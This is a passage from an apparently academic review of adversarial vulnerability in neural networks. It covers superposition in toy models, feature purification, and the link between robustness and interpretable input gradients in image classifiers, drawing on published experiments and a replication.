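According to the superposition explanation, networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because features that share neurons interfere with each other. An attacker can exploit this interference, so the patterns an attack changes may be unrelated to the right answer, as long as they share neurons with a feature that is related to it. Adversarial training pushes the network to reduce the interference, which should also make the network easier to interpret.

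Most of the evidence comes from very small networks trained on artificial data, where researchers know the features in advance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the model that later work on this view builds on.

### More features than neurons

The input to the toy model is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S* and otherwise random between 0 and 1. *S* is the sparsity of the features, which is a property of the data and says nothing about the network's weights. The model compresses the input into *m* hidden numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

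$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column *W*ᵢ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature *i* in the hidden layer. Training minimizes the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on features the researchers designate as important. Before the bias and the ReLU, feature *j* adds its value times the dot product *W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ to output *i*. This dot product measures the overlap between the two features, and the false activation it causes is called interference. A space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* perpendicular directions, so the model must either leave out some features or have some interference.

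The smallest case has two features and one hidden number. The model can keep the first feature and ignore the second, with *W* = (1, 0), or store both in opposite directions, with *W* = (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call the second arrangement an antipodal pair. With this arrangement, the input (0.8, 0) gives a hidden number of 0.8, and the two sums before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns −0.8 into 0, so the model rebuilds the input perfectly. It fails only when both features are present. For example, the input (0.8, 0.5) gives a hidden number of 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0).

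Which arrangement is better depends on how often both features are present at once. Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the chance that a feature is present, and let both features be equally important. A model that ignores the second feature can do no better than guess its average, which gives a squared error of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. The antipodal pair, with no bias, gives an error of *p*²/3. When both features are always present, the error is 0.083 for ignoring one and 0.333 for the pair. When each is present 5% of the time, the errors are 0.0160 and 0.0008. The pair is better whenever *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. Elhage and colleagues trained models of this size and found a similarly abrupt switch between the two arrangements.

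The same reasoning applies to larger models. When features are very sparse, almost every nonzero input contains only one feature, so errors from inputs with several features hardly affect the average loss. With one feature present, negative overlaps cause no error because the ReLU removes their effect. A negative bias cancels small positive overlaps. If a feature at full strength adds 0.1 to another feature's output, a bias of −0.1 brings that output back to zero. The bias also lowers the output when its own feature is present, and the model compensates with slightly longer directions. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the loss.

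A simple count measures how much superposition a trained toy model has. The column for a represented feature has a length of about 1, and the column for an ignored feature has a length of about 0. Adding up the squares of all the weights therefore roughly counts the represented features, and dividing by the number of hidden dimensions gives

$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

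A model that represents 40 features in 20 dimensions scores 2, and any score above 1 means superposition. In models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the score stayed at 2 over a wide range of sparsity instead of rising smoothly as features became sparser. It stayed there because the features had formed antipodal pairs.

They also calculated the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

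$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with no overlaps has a *D* of 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2. Five features arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions have 2/5 each.

### How an attacker uses the overlaps

Suppose 25 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker has an L2 budget of 1. The attacker can spread the budget evenly by changing each feature by 0.2, since 25 × 0.2² = 1. Each change moves the target's output by only 0.02, but together they move it by 0.5. A bias of −0.1, which would cancel any one of these features at full strength, only reduces the total to 0.4. If the changes had random signs, most would cancel, and the target's output would typically move by about 0.1.

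For *k* features with overlap *c* and a budget of *ε*, each feature gets *ε*/√*k*, and the target moves by

$$k\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot c \;=\; \varepsilon\, c\,\sqrt{k}$$

Random changes have an effect of about *εc* however many features there are, while the attacker's effect grows with √*k*. A budget of 1 is large enough to switch the target feature itself fully on. That would be a real change to the feature, whereas here the target's output responds even though the target stays absent from the input. With overlaps of 0.1, the indirect attack needs 100 overlapping features to be as strong as changing the target directly.

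When the overlaps differ, the best attack changes each feature in proportion to its overlap, and the target moves by *ε* times the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps. If the feature directions have length 1, that sum equals 1/*D*ᵢ − 1. If all features also have equal shares of the space, 1/*D*ᵢ is the number of features per dimension. The indirect attack then moves the target by *ε* at two features per dimension and by 2*ε* at five. This calculation leaves out the ReLU and the bias, but it shows why vulnerability should rise with superposition.

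Elhage and colleagues tested this with attacks up to 10% of the average input length. Attacks found by gradient descent often failed because most ReLUs were at zero and gave no gradient. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights and used whichever did the most damage. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

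Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute the fragility of non-robust features to the data. In the toy model, a feature is fragile because of how the network stores it, and it would be safe if it had its own dimension. More training data would not help, because superposition is the best solution for sparse data even when the data are unlimited.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the interpretability company Goodfire, combines the two accounts. It argues that the toy features an attack exploits are real features of the data, which could explain why Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned to recognize real deer by training on images of other things that an attack had pushed toward "deer".

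### Adversarial training in the toy model

If superposition makes a model vulnerable to attacks, training the model to resist them should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues tested this idea briefly but did not pursue it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks with 80% of the length of the input, which they considered unreasonably large.

Gorton and Lewis made a fuller test with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They first trained 30 ordinary models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. To attack a model, they added a little noise to the input, which avoids the problem of missing gradients, and took one gradient step with an L2 budget of 10% of the input's length. They then trained new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs for 150,000 steps:

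$$L_{\text{adv}} = 0.5\, L(x) + 0.5\, L(x_{\text{adv}})$$

At a given feature sparsity, the adversarially trained models were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the 100 features instead of the 20 hidden units, but a score above 1 would hardly be possible with that divisor.) Gorton and Lewis also compared one ordinary model with one robust model and found that the average interference between different features was about half as large in the robust one.

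These experiments are better evidence of causation than a correlation would be. Among the ordinary models, sparser features led to more superposition and more vulnerability, but the test data changed along with the sparsity. Adversarial training changed the amount of superposition while the data stayed the same. Gorton and Lewis suggest this happens because ordinary training keeps interference low on average, which rare combinations of features barely affect, while adversarial training penalizes the worst combination the attacker can produce.

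The number of features per dimension does not fully explain vulnerability. Robust models were often less vulnerable than ordinary models with the same number. Vulnerability otherwise rose with superposition, but it also dipped sharply where the features formed antipodal pairs. The formula for the indirect attack does not predict this dip, because it gives a single overlap of −1 as much weight as 100 overlaps of 0.1. The dip may occur because the two sums in an antipodal pair are always opposite before the bias and the ReLU, so an attack can hardly make both outputs active at once. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but they conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

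*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used the same toy setup to study how adversarial training affects individual features. The robust models represented fewer features than the ordinary ones. The features they dropped had more interference on average than those they kept, most of which were in nearly antipodal arrangements.

In the toy model, adversarial training makes features easier to separate partly by deleting some of them. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that robust models would perform worse for this reason. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* identifies the dropped features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which would unify the two explanations. But all the features in this setup are equally common and important, so nothing in the data makes one more fragile than another. The result therefore does not show that the features a real network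 drops would be ones that people cannot see.

### A formula for the best attack

The toy model rebuilds its input, while most networks that people attack are classifiers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first posted in 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built a toy classifier. Each input contains some evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A matrix *W*ₑ compresses the input into *m* hidden numbers, and each class *c* has a vector *w*_c whose dot product with the hidden numbers is the score for that class. With more classes than hidden numbers, the class vectors have to overlap. Because a fixed rule defines the correct label, the researchers could recompute it after each attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

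To turn class *s* into class *t*, an attacker wants to raise the score of *t* relative to that of *s*. A perturbation *δ* changes this difference by (*w*_t − *w*_s) · *W*ₑ*δ*. For a given length, *δ* has the greatest effect when it points in the same direction as the vector it is multiplied by, so the best attack within an L2 budget of *ε* is

$$\delta^{*} = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)}{\lVert W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)\rVert}$$

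Each input therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and *w*_t − *w*_s. In one of the paper's examples, three classes share two dimensions, and the directions of classes 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the direction of class 3 is exactly between them, an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 points along (1, −1) instead, the attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

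Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations scored 0. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two should agree whether or not the features overlap. The network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients.

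Varying the amount of superposition provides better evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell steeply as the number of classes per dimension increased. The number of classes alone does not explain the fall, because 10 classes in 5 dimensions gave 87.2% robust accuracy while 8 classes in 2 dimensions gave 11.1%.

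In 2026, Second Look Research, a group that repeats published studies, independently replicated the paper's main results. It ran the original code and also trained its own models. The group has also released retrained image classifiers from the paper as *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*. The table gives robust accuracy for 2 and 5 hidden dimensions.

| Hidden dimensions | Result from | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
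|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Paper | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 2 | Original code | 98.6% | 80.1% | 34.3% | 11.4% |
| 2 | Replication | 100% | 79.5% | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| 5 | Paper | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |
| 5 | Original code | 95.0% | 97.0% | 66.4% | 36.7% |
| 5 | Replication | 97.3% | 70.5% | 50.6% | 30.1% |

In the replication, robust accuracy also falls as superposition rises, but some of the figures differ from the original ones by more than 15 percentage points. The replicators trained for 20,000 steps rather than the original 5,000, and they think this made their two-dimensional models more robust. They also used stronger attacks, with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The original paper describes these settings, but its released code lacks them. The replicators attribute their lower figures with five dimensions to the stronger attacks.

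Their perturbations matched the formula with a cosine similarity of 1.00 in all three configurations. They ran PGD until it reached the strongest perturbation, while the original experiment stopped as soon as the answer changed. PGD also matched the formula when every class had its own dimension, even though those attacks failed, so a match is not evidence of superposition. The replicators added a stricter baseline by keeping only the random perturbations that changed the network's answer. These had a similarity to the formula of 0.64 for 6 classes, 0.43 for 30 and 0.21 for 90. Part of the original agreement, especially in the smallest model, therefore comes from selecting attacks that work.

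The theory would also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions in a model together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two models with the same arrangement have the same best attacks, even if one is rotated relative to the other. Stevinson and colleagues found that the arrangement depends on which inputs tend to occur together. When inputs were independent, models trained from different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data gave each class fixed neighbors that tended to occur with it, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. The replication found the same trend, with different percentages. It also found that when the hidden layer was short of space, features that often occurred together could collapse onto one direction, which would make them impossible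 to tell apart there.

None of these classifiers was adversarially trained. Their results support the claim that superposition makes networks vulnerable, but the evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition comes from the experiments with models that reconstruct their input.

### Mixtures that ordinary training leaves behind

An older theory also holds that adversarial training cleans up mixed features, but it does not blame a lack of space. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, assumed that each input is a sum of a few patterns from a large collection, plus noise:

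$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns of *M* are the *d* possible patterns, *z* contains their strengths, and *ξ* is the noise. Only about *s* of the strengths are nonzero in any one input. This is called a sparse-coding model. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths, to which every pattern contributes about equally. In the main version of the theory, the patterns are perpendicular and there are as many dimensions as patterns, so nothing forces them to overlap.

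Allen-Zhu and Li studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They proved that ordinary training gives many of the neurons a large weight on a single pattern *M*ⱼ and a tiny weight on all the others. If the label is simply the sign of the sum of the strengths, and all constants are set to 1, the weights of such a neuron are

$$w \approx M_j + \frac{s}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j} M_{j'}$$

They call the second term a dense mixture. It hardly affects the network's response to ordinary inputs, which contain few patterns, but an attacker can make its effect large by changing all the patterns at once.

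For example, suppose there are a million possible patterns and each input contains 400 of them, with strengths of +0.05 or −0.05. The sum of the strengths is typically about 1 in size. Each neuron gives a weight of 400/1,000,000 = 0.0004 to every pattern other than its own. About 400 neurons are active on any input, so together they add about 0.16 to the weight of every pattern. This makes the output 16% larger on an ordinary input. But an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.01 can change each of the million patterns by 0.00001, which shifts the output by 1.6 and reverses most answers. Without the mixtures, the best attack with this budget would change only the 400 patterns that are present, by 0.0005 each, and shift the output by 0.2.

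The mixtures build up because gradient descent proceeds by small local steps. The sum of all the patterns is correlated with the label, so each step adds a little of that sum to every neuron, and training on ordinary inputs creates no pressure to remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the resulting network classifies clean inputs almost perfectly but is almost never right under attack, even with unlimited data. Starting from pure features would not help, because further ordinary training would still add the mixtures.

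Adversarial inputs contain enough of the mixture to affect the loss, so adversarial training removes it. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that training against a simple one-step attack makes the network robust to every perturbation within the L2 limit, while changing the weights by only a very small fraction of their size. On this theory, adversarial training removes a small impurity from each existing feature, which they call feature purification, without adding or dropping features.

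In the toy model of superposition, a network loses features as it becomes robust, because its hidden layer has no room to store all of them cleanly. But in the sparse-coding model, the network can keep every feature and still be robust. If purification is the main process in real networks, adversarial training could make features clearer without making the network represent fewer of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They took an ordinary ResNet-34 with over 80% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, then trained it adversarially until it had over 65% clean and over 42% robust accuracy. Most neurons' weights kept a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of around 0.8 or more between the old and new weights. Both sets of weights were far from the random starting weights. Pictures of what the neurons responded to became visibly cleaner.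 The high similarity fits the theory, but it arises partly because adversarial training started from the trained ordinary network. Training two networks separately would not allow this neuron-by-neuron comparison.

The theory depends on the assumption that training uses gradient descent. A robust network also minimizes the ordinary loss in this setting, so the loss alone does not explain why training produces a fragile one. The theory also depends on the assumption that the inputs are sparse combinations of patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that for some other kinds of data, such as well-behaved clusters with a linear boundary between them, ordinary training already finds the most robust classifier.

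The cutoff in the ReLU matters as well. With a suitable bias, a neuron does not respond to the tiny changes that an attacker makes to absent patterns. A linear classifier cannot do this. In the example with a million patterns, a perturbation of length 0.001 would be enough to shift its output by 1, while the purified network would need one of about 0.05. The results also extend to patterns with small overlaps, but Allen-Zhu and Li made the patterns perpendicular to show that the mixtures do not come from overlap.

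Their proof simplifies training by raising the biases on a fixed schedule and starting adversarial training from a normally trained network. They argue that adversarial training from random weights would avoid learning the mixtures in the first place. They also note that natural images have much more structure than sparsity, so the impurities in a real network may be more than dense mixtures.

### From toy models to image classifiers

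A toy model can show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, with an extra layer of 2 to 10 numbers just before the ten class scores. They used the overlaps between the class vectors to predict how an attack that changed the answer from one class to another would affect the other eight classes. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with 2 numbers in the layer and 0.16 with 10, where the classes no longer had to overlap.

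However, the wider layer did not make the networks much more robust. Under a small L∞ attack of 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% when the layer had 2 numbers and 13.8% when it had 10, although clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that vulnerability does not come only from reduced capacity. The figures also suggest that overlap between the class vectors is not the main reason these networks are vulnerable, since attacks that exploit the overlap when it exists can still succeed without it. Earlier layers may contain superposition too, but nobody has a list of their features, so the overlaps there can't be calculated. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

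Without such a list, it is also hard to check whether adversarial training reduces superposition outside toy models. Gorton and Lewis had to use the errors of sparse autoencoders as a substitute measure of superposition in ResNet-18. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training can increase the number of features in some networks.

The toy experiments also do not show that reducing superposition makes neurons more readable. The hidden layer in the adversarial training experiments has no ReLU, so rotating all its directions together does not change what the model does, and its individual neurons have no special role. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU in the hidden layer. Many of its neurons represented a single feature when features were common, and more became polysemantic as features grew sparser. But the adversarial training experiments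 did not use this version or test whether people could interpret the model. Removing interference is not enough to give each neuron one meaning. For example, two features stored along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular and do not interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

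## The view that adversarial training mainly cleans up input gradients

A narrower explanation is that adversarial training mainly makes the output less sensitive to changes that make an image less realistic, such as added static. The remaining gradient consists of changes that turn one realistic image into another, so it looks like parts of objects when displayed as an image. This explanation does not require adversarial training to change which features the network represents.

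A clean input gradient is no evidence about what individual neurons do, as the five-neuron network C showed. For example, SmoothGrad, a method for drawing gradients, averages a network's gradients over many noisy copies of an image. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju observe in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) that this average tends to look sharper than the plain gradient of an ordinary network. The averaging doesn't change any of the network's weights.

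Feature visualization follows a single neuron's gradient, so a similar smoothing could make the visualizations of robust networks readable even if each neuron still responds to several unrelated things. This would fit the tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which a robust network did better with visualizations but not clearly better with real photographs.

### Distance to the boundary and alignment with the image

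For the simplest classifiers, being robust and having an image-like gradient are the same thing. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) starts with a linear classifier that has two classes and no bias. The classifier's score is the dot product *w* · *x* of the weights and the image, and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is *w*.

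To change the answer, an attacker has to add a perturbation *e* for which *w* · *e* outweighs *w* · *x* and has the opposite sign. A perturbation of a given length changes the score most when it lies along *w*, and the change is then the length of *e* times the length of *w*. The shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, where the answer changes, therefore has length

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\lVert w\rVert} = \lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\varphi|$$

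where *φ* is the angle between the image and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call the middle expression the alignment. The length of the image is fixed, so the only way to move the boundary further away is to turn the gradient toward the image or directly away from it.

Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.8, which gives it a length of 1. With weights (1, −1), the boundary is 0.14 away. With weights (1, 0), it is 0.6 away. With weights (3, 4), which are proportional to the image, it is 1 away, the largest distance any weights can give.

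A bias *b* loosens the connection, because the distance becomes |*w* · *x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖ and can grow without any change in the angle. The same thing happens in deep networks. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling the image doubles every score, and it follows that each score equals the dot product of the image with that score's gradient. With biases, there is an extra term *β*ᵢ(*x*) that collects their contributions:

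$$s_i(x) = x\cdot\nabla s_i(x) + \beta_i(x)$$

Let *i* be the class the network chooses, *j* the rival class with the nearest boundary, and *g* the gradient of the difference between their scores. If the network were linear around the image, the distance to the boundary would be

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{s_i(x)-s_j(x)}{\lVert g\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{|x\cdot g|}{\lVert g\rVert} + \frac{|\beta_i(x)-\beta_j(x)|}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

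When the last term is large, the distance can be large even though *g* looks nothing like the image. Another gap is that people usually plot the gradient of the winning score, which can point in a different direction from *g*. The network is also not really linear between the image and the boundary, but the linear estimate closely tracked the distances that a strong attack found on both MNIST and ImageNet.

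Etmann and colleagues tested the connection on networks that they made robust by penalizing the squared length of the loss gradient instead of using adversarial training. They trained 16 MNIST networks with different penalties and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in the same way. On both datasets, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary generally had a larger median alignment. Within a single MNIST network, the images furthest from the boundary also had the best-aligned gradients, but distance and alignment had no visible correlation within a single ImageNet network.

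The bias terms help explain the difference. In the least robust ImageNet network, the dot product *x* · *g* was about 40% as large as the difference between the two scores, and this ratio rose to almost 100% in the most robust one. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty makes these networks more linear, which strengthens the connection between robustness and alignment. On MNIST, the ratio started near 100% and fell below 50% once the median distance passed about 2.4. Alignment stopped rising at the same point.

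Alignment is also an imperfect measure of whether a gradient makes sense. The background of an MNIST digit is zero, so the gradient there adds nothing to *x* · *g*. Yet a missing stroke in the background may be what separates a 3 from an 8, and marking that spot lowers the gradient's alignment. Recoding the same pixels on a different scale also changes alignment. For nearly linear networks, geometry alone is enough to connect robustness with image-like gradients. The evidence for a common cause in ImageNet networks is a trend across networks that does not hold from image to image.

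### Gradients that stay close to realistic images

Most possible arrays of pixels look like static. Only a tiny fraction are realistic images, which researchers often picture as a curved surface, called the image manifold, in the space of all possible arrays. Changing the pose or lighting of an object moves an image along this surface, while adding static moves it off.

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, measured how far attacks move an image from the manifold. They trained a generative network to compress an image to a short list of numbers and rebuild it, so that the rebuilt image should lie near the manifold. They then used the distance between an image and its rebuilt version to measure how unrealistic the image was. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), adversarial examples made for adversarially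 trained networks were closer to the manifold than those made for ordinary networks. Allowing larger changes to the images during training brought them closer still. Because an attack follows the loss gradient, Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training confines the gradient to the manifold.

Kim and colleagues propose that ordinary training tilts the decision boundary. If two classes form long, thin clouds of points, a classifier can separate them perfectly with a boundary that runs close to both, but the shortest path across that boundary then leads away from the data. Adversarial training penalizes a boundary this close to the points, which removes the tilt, so the shortest path across leads toward the other class. Kim and colleagues saw this in a network with two inputs, where training with stronger attacks removed more of the tilt. The two-cloud calculation by Ilyas and colleagues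 describes the same effect, with the gradient turning toward the line between the class centers. The explanation remains a conjecture for image networks.

Kim and colleagues warned that a sharp gradient image may not reflect how the network makes decisions. Some older methods, such as guided backpropagation, produce crisp images mainly by recovering parts of the input, regardless of what the network decides. Kim and colleagues therefore scored gradients with a test called Remove and Retrain. It ranks the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image by the gradient, replaces the top 10% to 90% with a constant, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy drops. A companion test removes the lowest-ranked pixels instead, which should reduce accuracy only slightly if the ranking is good. Both tests score the gradient's ranking relative to a random one.

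Among these networks, the scores mostly rose with the training budget and fell almost steadily as accuracy on clean images increased. The one exception to both trends was the plain gradient of L2-trained networks in the companion test. L∞ training gave sparse, broken-up gradients that were better at identifying unimportant pixels, while L2 training gave smoother ones that were slightly better at identifying important pixels.

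Kim and colleagues took the scores as evidence that the gradients of robust networks better reflect the networks' internal representations. But the accuracy drop occurs in a newly trained network, so it shows that the chosen pixels carry information about the label, not that the robust network used them. It also gives no information about hidden neurons.

### Robustness without adversarial training

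If clean gradients come from robustness in general, they should also appear in networks that never trained on attacks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked at randomized smoothing, which replaces a network *f* by its average output over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

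This average cannot change quickly, so it comes with a guarantee. If the two highest class probabilities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

can change the answer. With *σ* = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the guaranteed L2 distance is 0.73.

Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added random noise but no adversarial examples. Starting from a photograph, they took 300 gradient steps to raise the smoothed score of another class, allowing a total L2 change of 40. The results resembled the target class, as they do for adversarially trained networks. The steps tended to produce one coherent object when the noise level *σ* was 1, but scattered features of the class across the image when it was 0.25. Also training the base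 network adversarially made little difference.

Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye. Their result rules out explanations that depend on the details of adversarial training, but it does not show whether the features changed or only the gradients. Like adversarial training, training with noise discourages a network from relying on faint patterns, as the account of Ilyas and colleagues requires. Averaging over noisy copies may also clean up the gradient, although images made with one noisy copy per step looked only slightly less developed than those made with 20.

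Later work gave clearer evidence that attribution maps can improve without an equal gain in resistance to attacks. In *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) compared adversarial training with Jacobian regularization, which penalizes the size of the gradients of all class scores. They used ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and scored attribution maps on stability, faithfulness to the network's output and simplicity. Jacobian regularization improved the maps about as much as adversarial training did. But under attack, a VGG19 network had only 15% accuracy after Jacobian regularization, compared with 42% after adversarial training, despite similar accuracy on clean images. Moshe and colleagues suspect that interpretability depends more on stability under random noise near realistic images than on resistance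 to the worst-case change.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues turned the idea of a gradient that stays on the manifold into a measurable quantity. At any image, the manifold has a tangent space, which contains the directions that lead along the surface. Let *u* be random noise and *u*_off the part of it that is perpendicular to the tangent space. An output *f* is off-manifold robust to degree *ρ* if

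$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\le\; \rho$$

A small *ρ* means that almost all of the response to noise comes from the part of the noise that leads to other realistic images. For very small noise, the change in *f* is the dot product of the gradient and the noise, and the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the relevant gradient component, so *ρ* equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If the gradient has a component of 3 along the manifold and 4 perpendicular to it, the share is 16/25, or 0.64. If training shrinks the perpendicular component to 1, the share falls to 0.1, and a picture of the gradient looks very different even though the component along the manifold is the same.

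This equivalence is close to a restatement, since it connects two descriptions of the same gradient. The claim that robust training shrinks the off-manifold part first does need evidence, because the usual methods penalize sensitivity in every direction alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss explains the difference. A classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell classes apart, so reducing it raises that loss, but the network can reduce off-manifold sensitivity without losing accuracy on realistic images.

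They also considered the best possible classifier, which knows the exact distribution of images in each class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x) = \nabla\log p(x\mid y) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j)$$

Every term on the right points along the manifold, so the whole gradient does too. Any part of the image that is unrelated to the label, such as the background, contributes the same amount to every term, and these contributions cancel because the probabilities add up to 1. The best classifier's gradient therefore covers only the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that these are the gradients people find meaningful.

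To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with randomized smoothing and with L2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers. They then compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, which estimate the direction that makes an image more realistic, using a standard measure of visual similarity. All the methods led through the same stages:

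- With weak robustness, the networks are accurate but respond more to off-manifold changes than to changes along the manifold, and their gradients look like noise.
- With more robustness, the response to off-manifold changes drops while the response along the manifold stays about the same. The gradients come to resemble those of the diffusion model. Srinivas and colleagues call this range Bayes-aligned, after the Bayes-optimal (best possible) classifier.
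- With excessive robustness, the response along the manifold drops as well. Accuracy falls steeply, and the gradients become less like those of the diffusion model.

Networks trained on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels also had the best gradients at an intermediate strength, so more robustness is not always better for interpretability. The scores that Kim and colleagues used kept rising as accuracy fell, but those scores measure how well a gradient ranks pixels, and a gradient can rank pixels well without looking realistic.

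Srinivas and colleagues also placed the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit, where it had no bearing on the label. An ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. Plain MNIST has no such irrelevant feature, since the background is blank and the whole digit helps to predict the label. Even the best classifier's gradient might therefore cover the entire digit, which would explain little.

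Off-manifold robustness could be a common cause of clean gradients and resistance to attacks, but it cannot fully explain adversarial vulnerability. Real images do not vary off the manifold, so learning only off-manifold patterns would not help a network classify them. Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned to classify real images from perturbations alone, so some of the patterns must lie along the manifold. The CIFAR-10 measurements cannot rule this out, because an autoencoder that compresses 3,072 pixel values into 128 numbers probably discards faint patterns, even predictive ones, which are then counted as off-manifold. Adversarial examples that exploit a quirk of one network, like those Nakkiran built, fit the narrower view better.

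### Training for clean gradients

If clean gradients and robustness share a cause, training for clean gradients might also produce robustness. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, gave each training image a target picture and added two terms to the loss. One rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target, and the other penalizes the gradient's length. The best targets were SmoothGrad pictures from a network trained with L2 adversarial training. For comparison, they used targets from an ordinary network and robust targets with their pixels shuffled. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under L∞ attacks.

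| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, budget 0.2 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 9.3% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (L2) | 99.4% | 73.0% | 90.3% | 25.4% |
| Jacobian regularization | 98.1% | 60.6% | 85.4% | 2.5% |
| Shuffled targets | 97.3% | 54.4% | 85.7% | 1.9% |
| Targets from ordinary network | 98.0% | 56.0% | 84.4% | 1.8% |
| Targets from robust network | 98.2% | 66.9% | 85.7% | 14.3% |

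On MNIST, shuffled targets gave about three quarters of the improvement, so most of it came from making gradients smaller rather than from what they looked like. On CIFAR-10, the content of the targets mattered far more. Noack and colleagues also found that Jacobian regularization produced smaller gradients than their method but less robustness, so gradient size is not the only factor.

These results do not show that interpretable gradients cause robustness, because the useful targets came from a network that was already robust, and the new network may have copied it. Noack and colleagues reply that the new network sometimes did better than the original. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, it kept 41.2% accuracy, compared with 32.1% for the network that supplied its targets. Even so, those targets depended on adversarial training.

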